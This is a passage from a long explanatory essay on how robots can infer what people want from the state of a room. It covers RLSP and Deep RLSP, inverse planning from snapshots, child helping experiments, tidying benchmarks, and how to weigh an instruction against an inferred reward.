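"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" contrasts its method, Deep RLSP, with an earlier one that learns from human preferences. In the earlier method, a person watches pairs of short clips and says which shows the better behaviour, and training the Cheetah to run forward takes 750 such comparisons. Deep RLSP needs none. A single state can replace so many comparisons partly because each comparison only picks one of two clips, while a state contains many precise measurements of a body that is already running.

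The saving is smaller than it looks, however, because the count leaves out the training that produced Deep RLSP's state. That state came from a Cheetah that had already learned to run from a reward function, whereas the 750 comparisons can teach a Cheetah to run when no Cheetah has run before. A person who wants a new behaviour can choose which of two clips comes closer to it, but has no example of the finished behaviour to take a state from.

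### A state during a task and a state before it

The argument for the balancing Cheetah resembles the one for the vase. Very few behaviours leave a Cheetah upright on its front leg, so it was probably trying to balance. Like short grass, the position has to be maintained, and a robot with a model of how bodies fall can infer the effort that kept the Cheetah up. Deep RLSP can learn a positive goal from one state, and the paper's title is accurate in that sense.

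But a robot can infer a goal from a single state only if the effort toward it is already under way. Suppose the robot comes in during the task, when Alice is holding a drill and has fixed one bracket to the wall. It has good reason to think that she wants a shelf. If it had come the day before, it might have found her reading on the sofa beside a bare wall, with nothing to suggest a shelf even if she had already decided to put one up. Every state in the Deep RLSP experiments came from a body that was already performing the skill.

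Deep RLSP would fail if it were given a state from before the task, for the same reason that RLSP would fail in an orchard where nobody had picked any apples. If a Cheetah had always stood still, even though its owner wanted it to run, accurate inverse models would produce histories with almost no forward speed, and the algorithm would learn to stand still.

The experiments also used the same simulated body for the "human" and the "robot", so the researchers could use the policy they had inferred for the human as the robot's policy. A household robot can't do this. If Alice's robot copied her policy, it would sit down on the sofa with her book. It has to infer her reward function and then plan for its own body, which Lindner and colleagues leave as an open question.

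The researchers also think Deep RLSP is very promising for learning safety constraints, such as not breaking the vase, but all their experiments were about imitating skills. The method's larger simulations therefore did not test whether it can learn what to avoid, which is what a single observed state should reveal best.

### People interrupted partway

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop RLSP's assumption that the robot arrives at the end of a person's plans, along with the fixed planning horizon *T*. Their algorithm supposes that a person is somewhere on the way from an unknown starting state to a goal, and that the snapshot could equally well have come from any point along the way. The probability of goal *g*, given snapshot *x*, is then

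$$P(g\mid x)\propto P(g)\sum_{\pi\text{ through }x}\frac{P(\pi\mid g)}{|\pi|}$$

Here *π* is a path from a possible starting state to the goal, and |*π*| is its length. The person is noisily rational, so direct paths are more probable than indirect ones. Dividing by the length accounts for a snapshot being less likely to show any particular moment of a long path than of a short one.

An earlier program by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the observed state. On a floor of 49 squares, it needed more than 300,000 journeys for each possible goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start at the observed state and trace paths backwards. They took the idea from computer graphics, where software follows rays of light from the camera back to the lamps because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. Deep RLSP also works backwards, but Chandra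 and colleagues' algorithm weights each path to correct for how it was chosen, so its estimates of the likelihood are right on average.

When both used ten samples per goal, the new algorithm was much more accurate than the older program, though not always close to exact. In the hardest of the main tests, its error was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (the right probabilities) to 1 (no overlap with them), against 0.99 for the older program. That comparison treated the new algorithm's own estimates from 1,000 samples as the right probabilities. When the researchers instead used 10,000 samples from the older program as the standard, the new algorithm's advantage shrank in some of the other tests. In one, its error was 0.38 and the older program's was 0.46.

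In the hardest test, a person is spelling a word with six letter blocks but has to leave before finishing, for example because of a fire alarm. The algorithm infers from the blocks left on the table which word the person was trying to spell and which blocks they touched. In another test, a person stands next to a green key in a grid of locked doors, and the algorithm infers that they want the blue gem that the key would let them reach. The researchers showed such snapshots to 200 people in each of three experiments, and the people's judgements agreed well with the algorithm's.

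These inferences go further than RLSP's because the algorithm infers a goal that differs from the observed state, since the finished word appears nowhere on the table. A robot that used it in a house full of moving boxes could conclude that Alice was moving to another house, provided that moving was among the goals it considered. RLSP and Deep RLSP produce a single set of weights, but this algorithm gives a probability for each goal, so a robot could tell when a snapshot left several goals plausible.

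In one example, a student looks for lunch where food trucks park in two places, one of them hidden behind a wall. The snapshot shows the student beside the wall, heading back towards a Korean truck, with a Lebanese truck on the far side. The algorithm infers that the student's favourite is probably Mexican food, which neither truck sells, because walking round the wall to look would have wasted time for somebody who wanted Korean food all along. Chandra and colleagues did not compare this example with people's judgements, and they told the algorithm beforehand which three cuisines were possible. Still, the example suggests that a robot could learn of a missing shelf from a failed search, for instance if it found Alice coming home empty-handed from a furniture shop.

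Without such a trace, the formula gives answers that have little to do with what Alice wants. Suppose she wants either to put up a shelf, which takes her through 20 states, or to hang a picture, which takes her through 4, and the robot thinks both equally likely. It finds her at the beginning, with nothing done. The chance of finding her in that state is 1/20 if she wants the shelf and 1/4 if she wants the picture, so the robot becomes 83 per cent sure that she is about to hang a picture, only because that job is shorter.

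The algorithm also assumes that Alice wants either the picture or the shelf. If the robot adds a third, equally likely possibility, that she likes the room as it is, the path to that goal contains only one state, so the chance of finding her in it is 1. The probabilities become 0.77 for leaving the room alone, 0.19 for the picture and 0.04 for the shelf. This brings back the status quo bias, which now counts most heavily against big jobs. Under RLSP's assumptions, difficulty had the opposite effect, because a hard job gave Alice a good reason for not having done it. RLSP assumes that she has already had her chance to act, while this algorithm allows that she is just getting started, and the robot can't tell from the bare wall which is right.

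### Goals that somebody supplies

Language models can guess goals from very little evidence, but they too need evidence that favors some goals over others. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model receives a description of some blocks on a table, a list of possible goals and the actions observed so far. In one case, it picked the right goal after a single action, somebody grasping a block. In another, the one observed action fitted all the candidates equally well, so the model sensibly gave them equal likelihoods, which leaves the robot's earlier beliefs about the goal unchanged.

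Several other systems act on a single state because somebody has chosen it as the goal. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a controller for a humanoid robot that can then take up a pose from one frame without further training. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) gives the calculation that such controllers use. A network *B* turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second list, *z*, specifies the controller's task. For a reward function *r*, *z* is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over many states. For a single goal state, *z* is $B(s)$. This step does not check whether anybody wants the goal state.

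Other methods use a set of examples in the same way. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, by Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), a user specifies a task by providing examples of success, and the robot learns to make such outcomes as likely as possible. *MURAL* (2021) uses a related approach. It trains a classifier to tell successful states from the states the robot reaches by itself, and uses the classifier's estimate of success as the reward. The examples are, by definition, states "in which the desired task has been accomplished".

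A robot using methods of this kind could build Alice a shelf that nobody has started, if she showed it pictures of rooms with shelves. It would learn what she wants from her choice of pictures. If its example of success were instead a picture of her room as it is now, it would work to keep the wall bare. These methods, like those of Lindner and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues, do not have to discover a welcome change from a scene in which nobody has chosen, begun or looked for it.

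## How people read what others have left behind

A visitor can learn no more from Alice's bare wall than the robot can. Yet people sometimes give a friend something the friend wanted but never mentioned, so they must be using other information. Psychologists have studied several of the skills involved, mostly with simple scenes and young children.

### Crumbs on a floor

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 adults plans of small rooms, each with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Each room had 49 squares, three coloured corners and up to three doors. The researchers told participants that someone had come in through a door and gone directly to one of the corners. Participants rated how likely each corner was to have been the person's goal and, if there were several doors, how likely the person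 was to have used each one.

The researchers compared these ratings with a computer model, the program that Chandra and colleagues later improved on. The model assumes that the person takes an efficient route and is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along it. For a door *d*, a goal *g* and a scene *s*,

$$p(d,g\mid s)\propto p(d,g)\sum_{t}p(s\mid t)\,p(t\mid d,g)$$

Here *t* is a possible route, and $p(t\mid d,g)$ is the probability that someone going from that door to that goal would take it. The term $p(s\mid t)$ is one divided by the length of the route if the crumbs lie on it, and zero if they don't. Suppose a room has one door, with a single direct route from it to each of three goals. The 6-square route to the sofa and the 9-square route to the fridge both pass through the crumbs, but the route to the desk doesn't. The values of $p(s\mid t)$ are then 1/6, 1/9 and 0, which give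 probabilities of 0.6 for the sofa, 0.4 for the fridge and 0 for the desk.

Across 23 rooms, the participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. People also tended to be unsure about the same rooms for which the model's answers were uncertain. To test whether participants were using a shortcut, such as choosing the corner nearest the crumbs, the researchers built a rival model that used only the distances and the number of doors. Its correlation was 0.49, even though they had trained it on the participants' answers.

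In another experiment, 160 people also saw which doors or corners the person had used on nine earlier visits. Their judgments correlated with the model's at 0.91, so people can combine a trace with what they know of someone's habits. Another 40 people drew the route they thought the person had taken, and the doors and corners in their drawings agreed well with the first group's ratings. A final 40 people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had left them. Their judgments matched the model's less closely, with a correlation of 0.76, and differed most when the evidence only weakly favored one answer.

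These figures measure agreement with a model rather than accuracy, because nobody had really walked through the rooms and so there was no true answer to get right. The participants could also take for granted that someone had been there and that the goal was one of three corners, whereas a robot in Alice's room could not. Without the crumbs, they would have had no reason to favour any corner. Alice's bare wall is like a room without crumbs, and the robot has no list of what she might want there.

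A missing object can be a trace too. Lopez-Brau and colleagues mention one apple tree with no apples in a row of trees full of ripe ones. Somebody probably picked its fruit, because the neighbouring trees show how it would look if nobody had. The researchers also describe a test with upside-down cups. Lifting a cup full of rice will probably spill some grains, but someone can lift a cup holding a few large stones without leaving a trace. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted the rice, but only weak evidence about the stones. *What happened here?*, the 2021 study behind this example, found that children can reason from a conspicuous lack of traces as well as from traces. The intact vase is informative for the same reason as the clean table, since carelessness would probably have left a mark.

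Some traces show that a person wanted something they didn't have. *Traces of Our Past*, a review of this research by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), describes children looking at pictures of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. The children could judge whether somebody had been searching or just playing, and how well the person knew where to look. But this evidence comes from a search, as it did with the student looking for a food truck, and Alice has never searched for a shelf.

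### Passing over a banana

Knowing how much effort an option would have taken can help an observer learn more from someone's choice to leave it alone. *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) tested whether children reason this way. The full set of four experiments, with 96 children aged five and six, appeared in the same group's *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015).

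In one experiment, the experimenter told children that a puppet called Ernie could climb a short box easily, but that a tall box was hard for him and made him tired. She also showed him climbing the tall box slowly and running out of breath. Ernie then chose between a banana and a slice of watermelon. When both were on the short box, he took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one, he took the watermelon. The children then had to say which treat he liked more.

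Ernie had taken each treat once, so a child who ignored the effort of climbing would have had no reason to choose one over the other. Twelve of 16 children said Ernie preferred the banana. In a control group, the treats were on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie never had to climb. There, 7 of 16 children gave the corresponding answer. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, although the other experiments point the same way.

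The reasoning that the children needed can be written as two inequalities. Let *R* be what a treat is worth to Ernie and *C* the effort of reaching it. His choice on the short box shows that $R_{\text{banana}}>R_{\text{watermelon}}$. His other choice shows that $R_{\text{watermelon}}-C_{\text{short}}>R_{\text{banana}}-C_{\text{tall}}$. Together they give

$$0<R_{\text{banana}}-R_{\text{watermelon}}<C_{\text{tall}}-C_{\text{short}}$$

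So Ernie likes the banana more, but not by enough to justify the extra climb. The zero on the left comes entirely from the choice in which both treats took the same effort. Alice's bare wall gives only the limit on the right, because nobody has seen her choose when putting up a shelf would take no effort.

In another experiment, children had to work out which of two puppets couldn't climb. They knew that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one puppet could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, and the cracker when the cookie was on the tall one. Neither tried the tall box, but 12 of 16 children said that Cookie Monster couldn't climb it. He had given up something he wanted, while Grover had lost nothing by taking the cracker. When the researchers reversed the roles, using clovers and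 daisies as the treats, 13 of 16 children correctly picked Grover.

This resembles the problem of Alice's wall, since the children explained why somebody had done nothing. But the experimenter had already told them what each puppet liked and that one puppet couldn't manage the tall box, so they only had to match a known obstacle to a known wish. A robot looking at a bare wall has to guess whether there is any wish or obstacle.

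Children can also set up a situation so that they learn something from somebody's choice. In a third experiment, they had to find out whether a puppet could climb by deciding which treat to put on a tall box and which on a short one. Fourteen of 16 put the puppet's favourite on the tall box. If he then takes the other treat, he probably can't climb, whereas he would take his favourite from the short box whether or not he could climb. Leaving a drill and brackets on Alice's table would be a similar test.

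### An adult who is trying and failing

A failed attempt can still show what someone wants. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested this with 24 toddlers aged 18 months. In each of ten tasks, an adult they had just met had trouble doing something. Each task also had a control version, in which the physical situation was much the same but nothing had gone wrong for the adult. Every child saw five tasks with the problem and the other five in the control version.

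| Task | The adult has a problem | Control | What both leave to be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops it and can't reach it | He throws it down on purpose | A marker on the floor |
| Book | It slips as he tries to put it on a stack | He places it next to the stack | A book beside a stack |
| Cabinet | He bumps into the closed doors while trying to put magazines inside | He bumps into the doors while lifting magazines on top | A closed cabinet |
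| Spoon | It falls through a hole in a box and he can't get it out | He throws it into the box on purpose | A spoon in a box |

The toddlers helped significantly more in the problem version of six tasks, including all four in the table. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once. They were not just putting things back where they had been, because then they would also have returned the marker that the adult threw down.

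A robot that saw only the result would have to treat both versions alike, because a book beside a stack looks the same whether or not somebody wanted it on top. The toddlers could tell the difference because they had watched the adult try. They rarely needed to be asked, since 84 per cent of their helping came in the first ten seconds, before he looked at them or spoke.

In the spoon task, the adult kept reaching through the small hole, while the toddlers opened a side flap that he didn't know about. His failure gave them evidence of what he wanted, and they used their own knowledge of the box to help him. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* (2018) argues that toddlers' success in such tasks depends partly on whether they can work out how to help. This may be one reason these toddlers did no better in the other four tasks than in the controls.

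Three young human-raised chimpanzees took similar tests. They reliably handed over objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, but didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand and what to do obvious. The experiment tested only three animals, so it is weak evidence of what chimpanzees in general can do.

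*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a 2024 review, reports that other researchers have replicated the main result of the test with objects out of reach. Infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru helped in similar situations without being asked or rewarded, though how often varied between cultures. They gave little or no help when the adult had no practical problem.

It is less clear how much of an attempt a toddler needs to see. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (2023), experimenters were meant to drop a pen, look at it for 15 seconds while saying "my pen", and then reach for it for another 15. Some began reaching immediately by mistake. The 61 children who saw this were about as likely to help as the 86 who saw the intended version. But in the intended version, children who hadn't helped in the first 15 seconds also saw the experimenter reach,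 so the comparison doesn't show that looking and speaking would have been enough.

### Problems that nobody has noticed

Toddlers can sometimes tell that an adult needs help without seeing the adult attempt anything. In *Young Children Proactively Remedy Unnoticed Accidents* (2013), Warneken tested whether they would help an adult who hadn't noticed cans rolling off a table and so gave no sign of needing help. In a 2015 summary of the research, Warneken wrote that children reliably returned the cans from the age of two, but not in matched controls where the adult needed no help. In *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (2017), Aime, Broesch and colleagues report that children in a small-scale society also help both with and without a request.

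The experiment with the cans is the most encouraging of these for a robot meant to help without being asked. The adult wasn't trying to pick up the cans and didn't know they had fallen. Still, Warneken points out that the children had to rely on the situation and on how the person had responded before. They had also seen the cans on the table, so they could help by putting them back. This is closer to protecting Alice's vase than to giving her a shelf, because the helper can tell from the earlier arrangement what to aim for.

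Even younger children take account of what an adult knows. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), in *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, hid an unpleasant object in an adult's path and watched 84 infants aged 12 or 18 months. The infants pointed at the object to warn her, but did so significantly less often if she had seen somebody put it there or if it was pleasant. Since the adult didn't know the unpleasant object was there, she couldn't have shown that she disliked it, so the infants had to assume that she did.

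Noticing who needs help seems to be harder than recognising a goal. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* (2019) found that preschoolers, but not infants, selectively helped people in need. A helper may therefore recognise someone's goal without considering whether they could reach it alone.

### Guessing from one's own case

The infants could assume that the adult would dislike the object because people tend to dislike the same things. Adults also make assumptions about each other from the state of a room. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a picture of a messy desk judged its owner to be disorganised. Unlike RLSP, they blamed the mess on a failing of the owner, who might still prefer a tidy desk. But their judgement may come from a stereotype, and it doesn't show that the owner would want a stranger to tidy up.

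None of these experiments asked anyone to find a welcome change in a scene where nobody had attempted it, and where there was no earlier arrangement to restore. Shared experience could still help with such a change by giving the observer a better belief to start from. Suppose a visitor sees books piled on Alice's floor. The visitor has lived with piles of books, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that someone in this position would like a shelf. If there is a 0.6 chance that something would have held Alice back, then

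$$P(\text{wants a shelf}\mid\text{no shelf})=\frac{0.8\times 0.6}{0.8\times 0.6+0.2}\approx 0.71$$

The same bare wall lowers the robot's belief from 0.3 to 0.20. The visitor's belief also falls, but it stays high enough that offering a shelf is reasonable.

That belief is reliable only if Alice resembles the people the visitor has in mind. A visitor who loves shelves would reach the same 0.71 even if Alice liked her books on the floor. The robot has no experience of owning books, so it would have to learn from other people's homes how often someone who keeps books in piles would welcome a shelf.

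## Learning how to tidy one room from many others

A robot that has seen many kitchens can notice a problem in Alice's kitchen that it could not find by looking at hers alone. Suppose her mug is on the floor. If the robot knows only this kitchen and assumes she could easily have picked the mug up, it will infer that she likes it there. Once it knows that most people keep mugs in a cupboard, it can consider that somebody just left this one on the floor. The other kitchens provide this evidence because the people who use them have already put their mugs away.

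Here is the calculation with illustrative numbers. Suppose 99 people in 100 want their mug in a cupboard and one wants it on the floor. A mug that belongs in the cupboard is on the floor 5 per cent of the time, and a mug that belongs on the floor is there 95 per cent of the time. Then

$$P(\text{misplaced}\mid\text{on the floor})=\frac{0.99\times 0.05}{0.99\times 0.05+0.01\times 0.95}\approx 0.84$$

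The robot should probably put the mug away. If 20 people in 100 like to keep books in piles on the floor, the same calculation for a pile of books gives only 0.17, and the robot should leave the pile alone.

Evidence from Alice's own home can outweigh the robot's data about other people. If she uses the mug and the robot finds it on the floor again the next day, the probability that it is misplaced falls from 0.84 to 0.22, because she may be the one person in 100 who keeps a mug there.

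The robot can't get the figure of 99 in 100 by counting mugs alone. With these numbers, it would find about six mugs on the floor in a tour of 100 kitchens, although only one owner wants a mug there. To tell that owner from the others, the robot would have to visit several times or ask, and most researchers have chosen to ask.

### Where the idea of a tidy room comes from

In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) had 75 people tidy simulated scenes, including a dining table and an office desk, by dragging objects in a web browser. They trained a neural network called NeatNet on the scenes of 67 people and tested it on the other eight. One part of NeatNet compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, and another uses the list to predict where that person would put any given set of objects. Because the list is short, it has to capture preferences that affect many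 objects at once. When the researchers plotted the lists for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate groups.

The eight testers scored the results from 0 to 10 for tidiness by their own standards. NeatNet averaged 8.76 when it restored a scene that the tester had already tidied, slightly more than an exact copy of the tester's own arrangement (8.51). Putting each object at its average position across the training users scored only 2.70, partly because an average can be a place that nobody chose. If half of all people put the fork to the left of the plate and half put it to the right, the average position is on the plate. When NeatNet had to place a fork that was missing from a person's example, it was off by about 1 centimetre, compared with 15 centimetres for the average position.

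NeatNet therefore gets its goal from rooms that other people tidied and one that the owner tidied. Dragging a cup across a screen takes almost no effort, so these scenes may be better evidence of what people want than real rooms, where things often stay put because moving them is a bother. But the participants could only move the objects they had, and couldn't make other changes such as putting up a shelf.

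*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) collected judgements instead of arrangements. In the study, 372 people were shown an object and a room, and asked where in the room the object would be before someone tidied up, where it would be afterwards, and where it was unlikely to be at either time. Their answers separate where objects are often found from where people want them. A cup is often on the sofa, for example, but few people would say it belongs there. The data cover 268 object categories and 17 room types, with ten people judging each object-room pair. An object counts as correctly placed if more than half of them say it belongs where it is.

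In the test built on these judgements, a simulated robot explores an unfamiliar house containing seven to ten objects. Three to five are misplaced, and the robot isn't told which. Kant and colleagues' robot decided what belonged where using a language model trained further on some of the judgements. It placed 30 per cent of objects correctly when their categories had appeared in its training and 23 per cent when they had not. It got a whole house right about 1 per cent of the time. Deciding where objects belonged was harder than finding them. With a perfect map of the house and its contents, the robot still placed only 44 per cent of the familiar objects correctly, whereas a robot that knew all the judgements but had to explore placed 64 per cent correctly. In some runs the robot also moved objects that were already in the right place.

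Even a perfect score would not have satisfied everyone. When the researchers gave the robot both the map and the judgements, on average only about 65 per cent of the judges agreed with each placement. The judges disagreed most about things like fruit, medicines and packaged food. If Alice keeps her fruit somewhere unusual, a robot that follows the majority will keep moving it.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gets the goal from the owner, who gives a few examples in words, such as that yellow shirts go in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model turns the examples into a general rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new objects. In 96 written scenarios, this method put 91.2 per cent of new objects in the right place, compared with 78.5 per cent when the model didn't state a rule first. In tests with a real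 robot, the method put away 85 per cent of objects correctly.

With no examples and only general knowledge to rely on, the model scored 45.6 per cent when choosing between two to five places. Wu and colleagues describe its choices as sensible but not what the particular person wanted. For example, putting shirts on a shelf is reasonable in general but wrong if Alice keeps hers in a drawer.

Unlike Housekeep, TidyBot also assumes that everything on the floor should be picked up, so it never has to decide whether something should stay there. TidyBot would learn from Alice's examples where her books go, but not whether she minds having them in piles.

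### How much of this works for real people

The scores from 2021 to 2023 came from separate tests, but researchers have since compared several of the methods on the same data. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to make six arrangements each of household objects in simulated places such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. They used these arrangements to build a test called PARSEC, in which a robot sees some of a person's earlier arrangements and a partly filled fridge or cabinet, and has to place the remaining objects where that person put them.

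NeatNet placed 28 per cent of the objects on the right surface, and a version of TidyBot that learned from one randomly chosen arrangement placed 44 per cent. A new method, ContextSortLM, placed 59 per cent. It uses a language model to combine several earlier arrangements with what is already in the fridge, and allows for objects that have more than one acceptable place. Collin and Ayub (2026) raised the share to 61 per cent in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, with a small model that is trained on one person's arrangements and uses a language model only when its own prediction is uncertain.

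These figures can't be compared directly with NeatNet's and TidyBot's earlier scores. NeatNet had little training data for each place, and its earlier score was a rating of tidiness, not a count of exact matches. TidyBot's earlier scenarios followed rules that its researchers had written, while real people are less consistent. One person in PARSEC put peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. An exact match is also a strict standard. When 108 other people compared the methods' arrangements, they accepted most variations, but objected when something irrelevant took up an easily reached shelf. A 2023 version of GPT-4 produced the 59 per cent and helped to produce the 61 per cent, so neither figure is good evidence of what current models can do.

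Collin and Ayub also tested whether a robot can identify objects that should be left out of a room. They had a language model invent 30 people with different habits, from one who displays as much as possible to one who leaves most things out of the room. ContextSortLM correctly left out only 22 per cent of the objects that these people would not have wanted in the room. The small model correctly left out 56 per cent, but it put only 17 per cent of the other objects in the right place. The combined system scored 39 per cent over both kinds of decision. Because the people were invented and the researchers adjusted the number of objects to be left out, these results are better evidence that placing objects and leaving them out are different skills than of how often a robot would be right in a home.

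In some of these tests, one or two of the objects already in the room were in the wrong place, which changed the scores by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the scores counted only the objects waiting to be placed, so a robot got no credit for noticing and fixing the misplaced ones. PARSEC also gives the robot a list of objects to place. Most of this progress is therefore in deciding where an object should go once someone has said that it should move.

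*RobotAgentBench* (2026) sets a more complete task, in which a robot must tidy a room of scattered belongings and leave correctly placed objects alone. The robot can find misplaced objects by comparing the room with a household memory that specifies where everything belongs. *RoboTidy* (2025) comes closer to learning from the room itself. Its system uses a language model to derive rules for the objects lying around from what is already in each container, so it too learns from the part of the room that somebody has already tidied.

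| Work | Where the positive goal comes from | What the robot must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kapelyukh and Johns | Scenes tidied by other people and by the owner | Where each object goes |
| Kant and colleagues | The judgement of a majority | Which objects to move, and where |
| Wu and colleagues | A few examples stated by the owner | Where each object on the floor goes |
| Ramachandruni and Chernova | The owner's earlier arrangements, the partly arranged scene and a language model's general knowledge | Where each listed object goes |
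| Collin and Ayub | The same sources, with invented owners in a second test | Where each listed object goes, or whether to leave it out |
| *RobotAgentBench* | A record of where things belong | Which objects to move |
| *RoboTidy* | The contents of containers in the room and a language model's general knowledge | Where each loose object goes |

### Common and wanted

People differ a great deal in how they arrange the same things. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange objects in a simulated kitchen and living room. For each pair of people, they divided the number of placements the two shared by the number of distinct placements the two made in total. The average was 0.27, equivalent to two people who each place ten objects agreeing on about four. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably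 because a stove or a sink limits where related things can sensibly go.

The participants also rated how satisfied they were with their arrangements and reported how they had chosen them. They tended to be more satisfied when they said they had put things where they fitted the space, were easy to reach, or were next to related things. The link with putting things where most people would expect them was weaker and could be due to chance, but the margin of error was wide, so convention may still matter to satisfaction. Fashae and colleagues suggest that convention mainly rules out bad places, such as a warm counter for food that spoils, and leaves people to choose among the rest for their own reasons. A robot could likewise use convention to avoid absurd suggestions.

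For bigger changes such as a shelf, a count of homes has a further problem. Let *w* be the share of households that want a shelf, and let *b* again be the probability that something held them back. If nobody puts up a shelf they don't want, the share of homes with a shelf is $w(1-b)$. Among the homes without one, the share that would welcome it is

$$\frac{w\,b}{1-w(1-b)}$$

Suppose the robot finds that 48 per cent of homes with as many books as Alice's have a shelf. All of these cases fit that count:

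| Share that want a shelf (*w*) | Chance that something stopped them (*b*) | Share of homes without a shelf that would welcome one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

The robot knows exactly how common shelves are but can't tell whether Alice would like one. Visiting more homes makes the 48 per cent more precise but doesn't separate *w* from *b*. To separate them, the robot needs some homes where it knows the obstacle. If a builder offers every flat in a block a free shelf and 80 per cent accept, then about 80 per cent want one when it takes no money or effort.

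This is less of a problem with mugs, because almost anyone can put a mug in a cupboard. Tidying suits the method so well partly because it consists of small, easy changes that most households have already made many times.

### Changes that few or no homes contain

If no household has made a change, then $w(1-b)$ is zero, either because nobody wants the change or because something has stopped everybody who does. As with the cliffs without warning signs, we can't tell which from even a million examples. A lease, for instance, may forbid every tenant in a building to drill into the walls.

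The robot could watch homes change over time. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a model a log of when objects moved in a home and has it choose which ones the robot should move now. If the chessboard goes from the bookshelf to the table at six and back at seven, the robot can learn to fetch it and put it away. The robot could not have learned from the state of the room at noon that anyone wanted either change. But somebody in the home already makes these changes, so the robot is learning a routine.

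People may also move things without changing their minds about where they want them kept. If Alice has flu and keeps her mugs by the bed for a week, a robot should not conclude that they belong there. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) tests robots in simulated households where, for example, a resident falls ill. The robots' accuracy in naming the right room for an object at first fell by 47 to 66 points, depending on how they stored what they had seen.

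Watching many homes over time could reveal a new improvement before it becomes common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flats have a hallway light that comes on when somebody walks in. From a single survey, the robot would learn only that such lights are unusual. In a second survey a year later, 45 of the other 900 flats have added one, and only one of the original 100 has removed it. If those rates continued, about 83 per cent of flats would eventually have one. The robot would therefore have good reason to suggest a light to Alice, even though most flats still lacked one.

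However, early adopters are not typical, because they bought the light expecting to like it, and Alice may have decided against it for good reasons. The robot could look instead at tenants who moved into a flat that already had the light. They didn't choose it, so the robot learns more if they keep it. But people tend to keep what they have, and removing a light takes some effort, so tenants who replace the light when it breaks would be better evidence.

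Comparisons between homes or over time cannot show that people like a change until at least one household has tried it. A language model may have an advantage here, because people write about things they wish they had as well as things they own. It could suggest a change that is absent from every home in the data, as assistants that offer unrequested help already try to do, but the suggestion would not show that Alice wants the change.

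In the study by Fashae and colleagues, some participants, when asked to comment on their arrangements, mentioned that the rooms lacked things such as hooks and power outlets. They could not add any, so nobody could have told from the finished rooms that they wanted them. The researchers found out because the questionnaire had a space for comments.

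## Adding instructions and questions to what the state shows

If Alice tells her robot to tidy a messy room, the reward specified by her instruction conflicts with the reward inferred from the state of the room, which favours leaving the room as it is. The robot needs both, because the instruction does not cover the vase and the state of the room does not show that Alice wants it tidy.

### Adding the two rewards

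In the gridworlds, Shah and colleagues had the robot maximize a weighted sum:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains the inferred weights, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the specified ones, and *λ* sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose the inferred reward subtracts one point for every object that leaves its present place and five points for a broken vase. The specified reward gives one point for every object the robot puts away and two for finishing early, which it can do only by walking through the vase and breaking it. If *λ* is below 1, putting an object away loses more than it gains, so the robot leaves the mess alone. If *λ* is above 2.5, finishing early gains more than breaking the vase loses, so the robot breaks it. If *λ* is between 1 and 2.5, the robot tidies the room and leaves the vase intact.

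Sometimes no value of *λ* works. If Alice seldom walked near the vase, the inferred weight on breaking it might be only −1.5, and the robot would walk through it whenever *λ* was above 0.75. Any *λ* high enough to make the robot tidy the room would then also make it break the vase. Shah and colleagues could tune *λ* because they knew Alice's true reward, which nobody would know in a real home. Shah and Krasheninnikov call the sum a simple heuristic, and say that ideally the robot would notice where the two rewards conflict and ask Alice how to proceed.

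Shah and colleagues also tried a method that looks more principled. They centred RLSP's prior, a bell curve, on the specified reward instead of on zero. The robot then starts from the instruction, and the state of the room moves the weights away from it. They used the result as the final reward without adding anything to it.

The conflict remains in the earlier example of the messy room. Alice could have tidied at any of ten steps and never did, and her instruction now puts a weight of 1 on tidiness. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the final weight is about −1.24 and the robot leaves the mess. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the final weight is about 0.45 and the robot tidies. The designer still has to choose a parameter, now the curve's width instead of *λ*. Shah and colleagues add that the curve is a poor model of Alice. She usually asks for something the room lacks, so her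 wishes as a whole will predictably differ from her instruction. But if the curve did not treat the specified weights as likely, the robot would have no reason to do what she asked.

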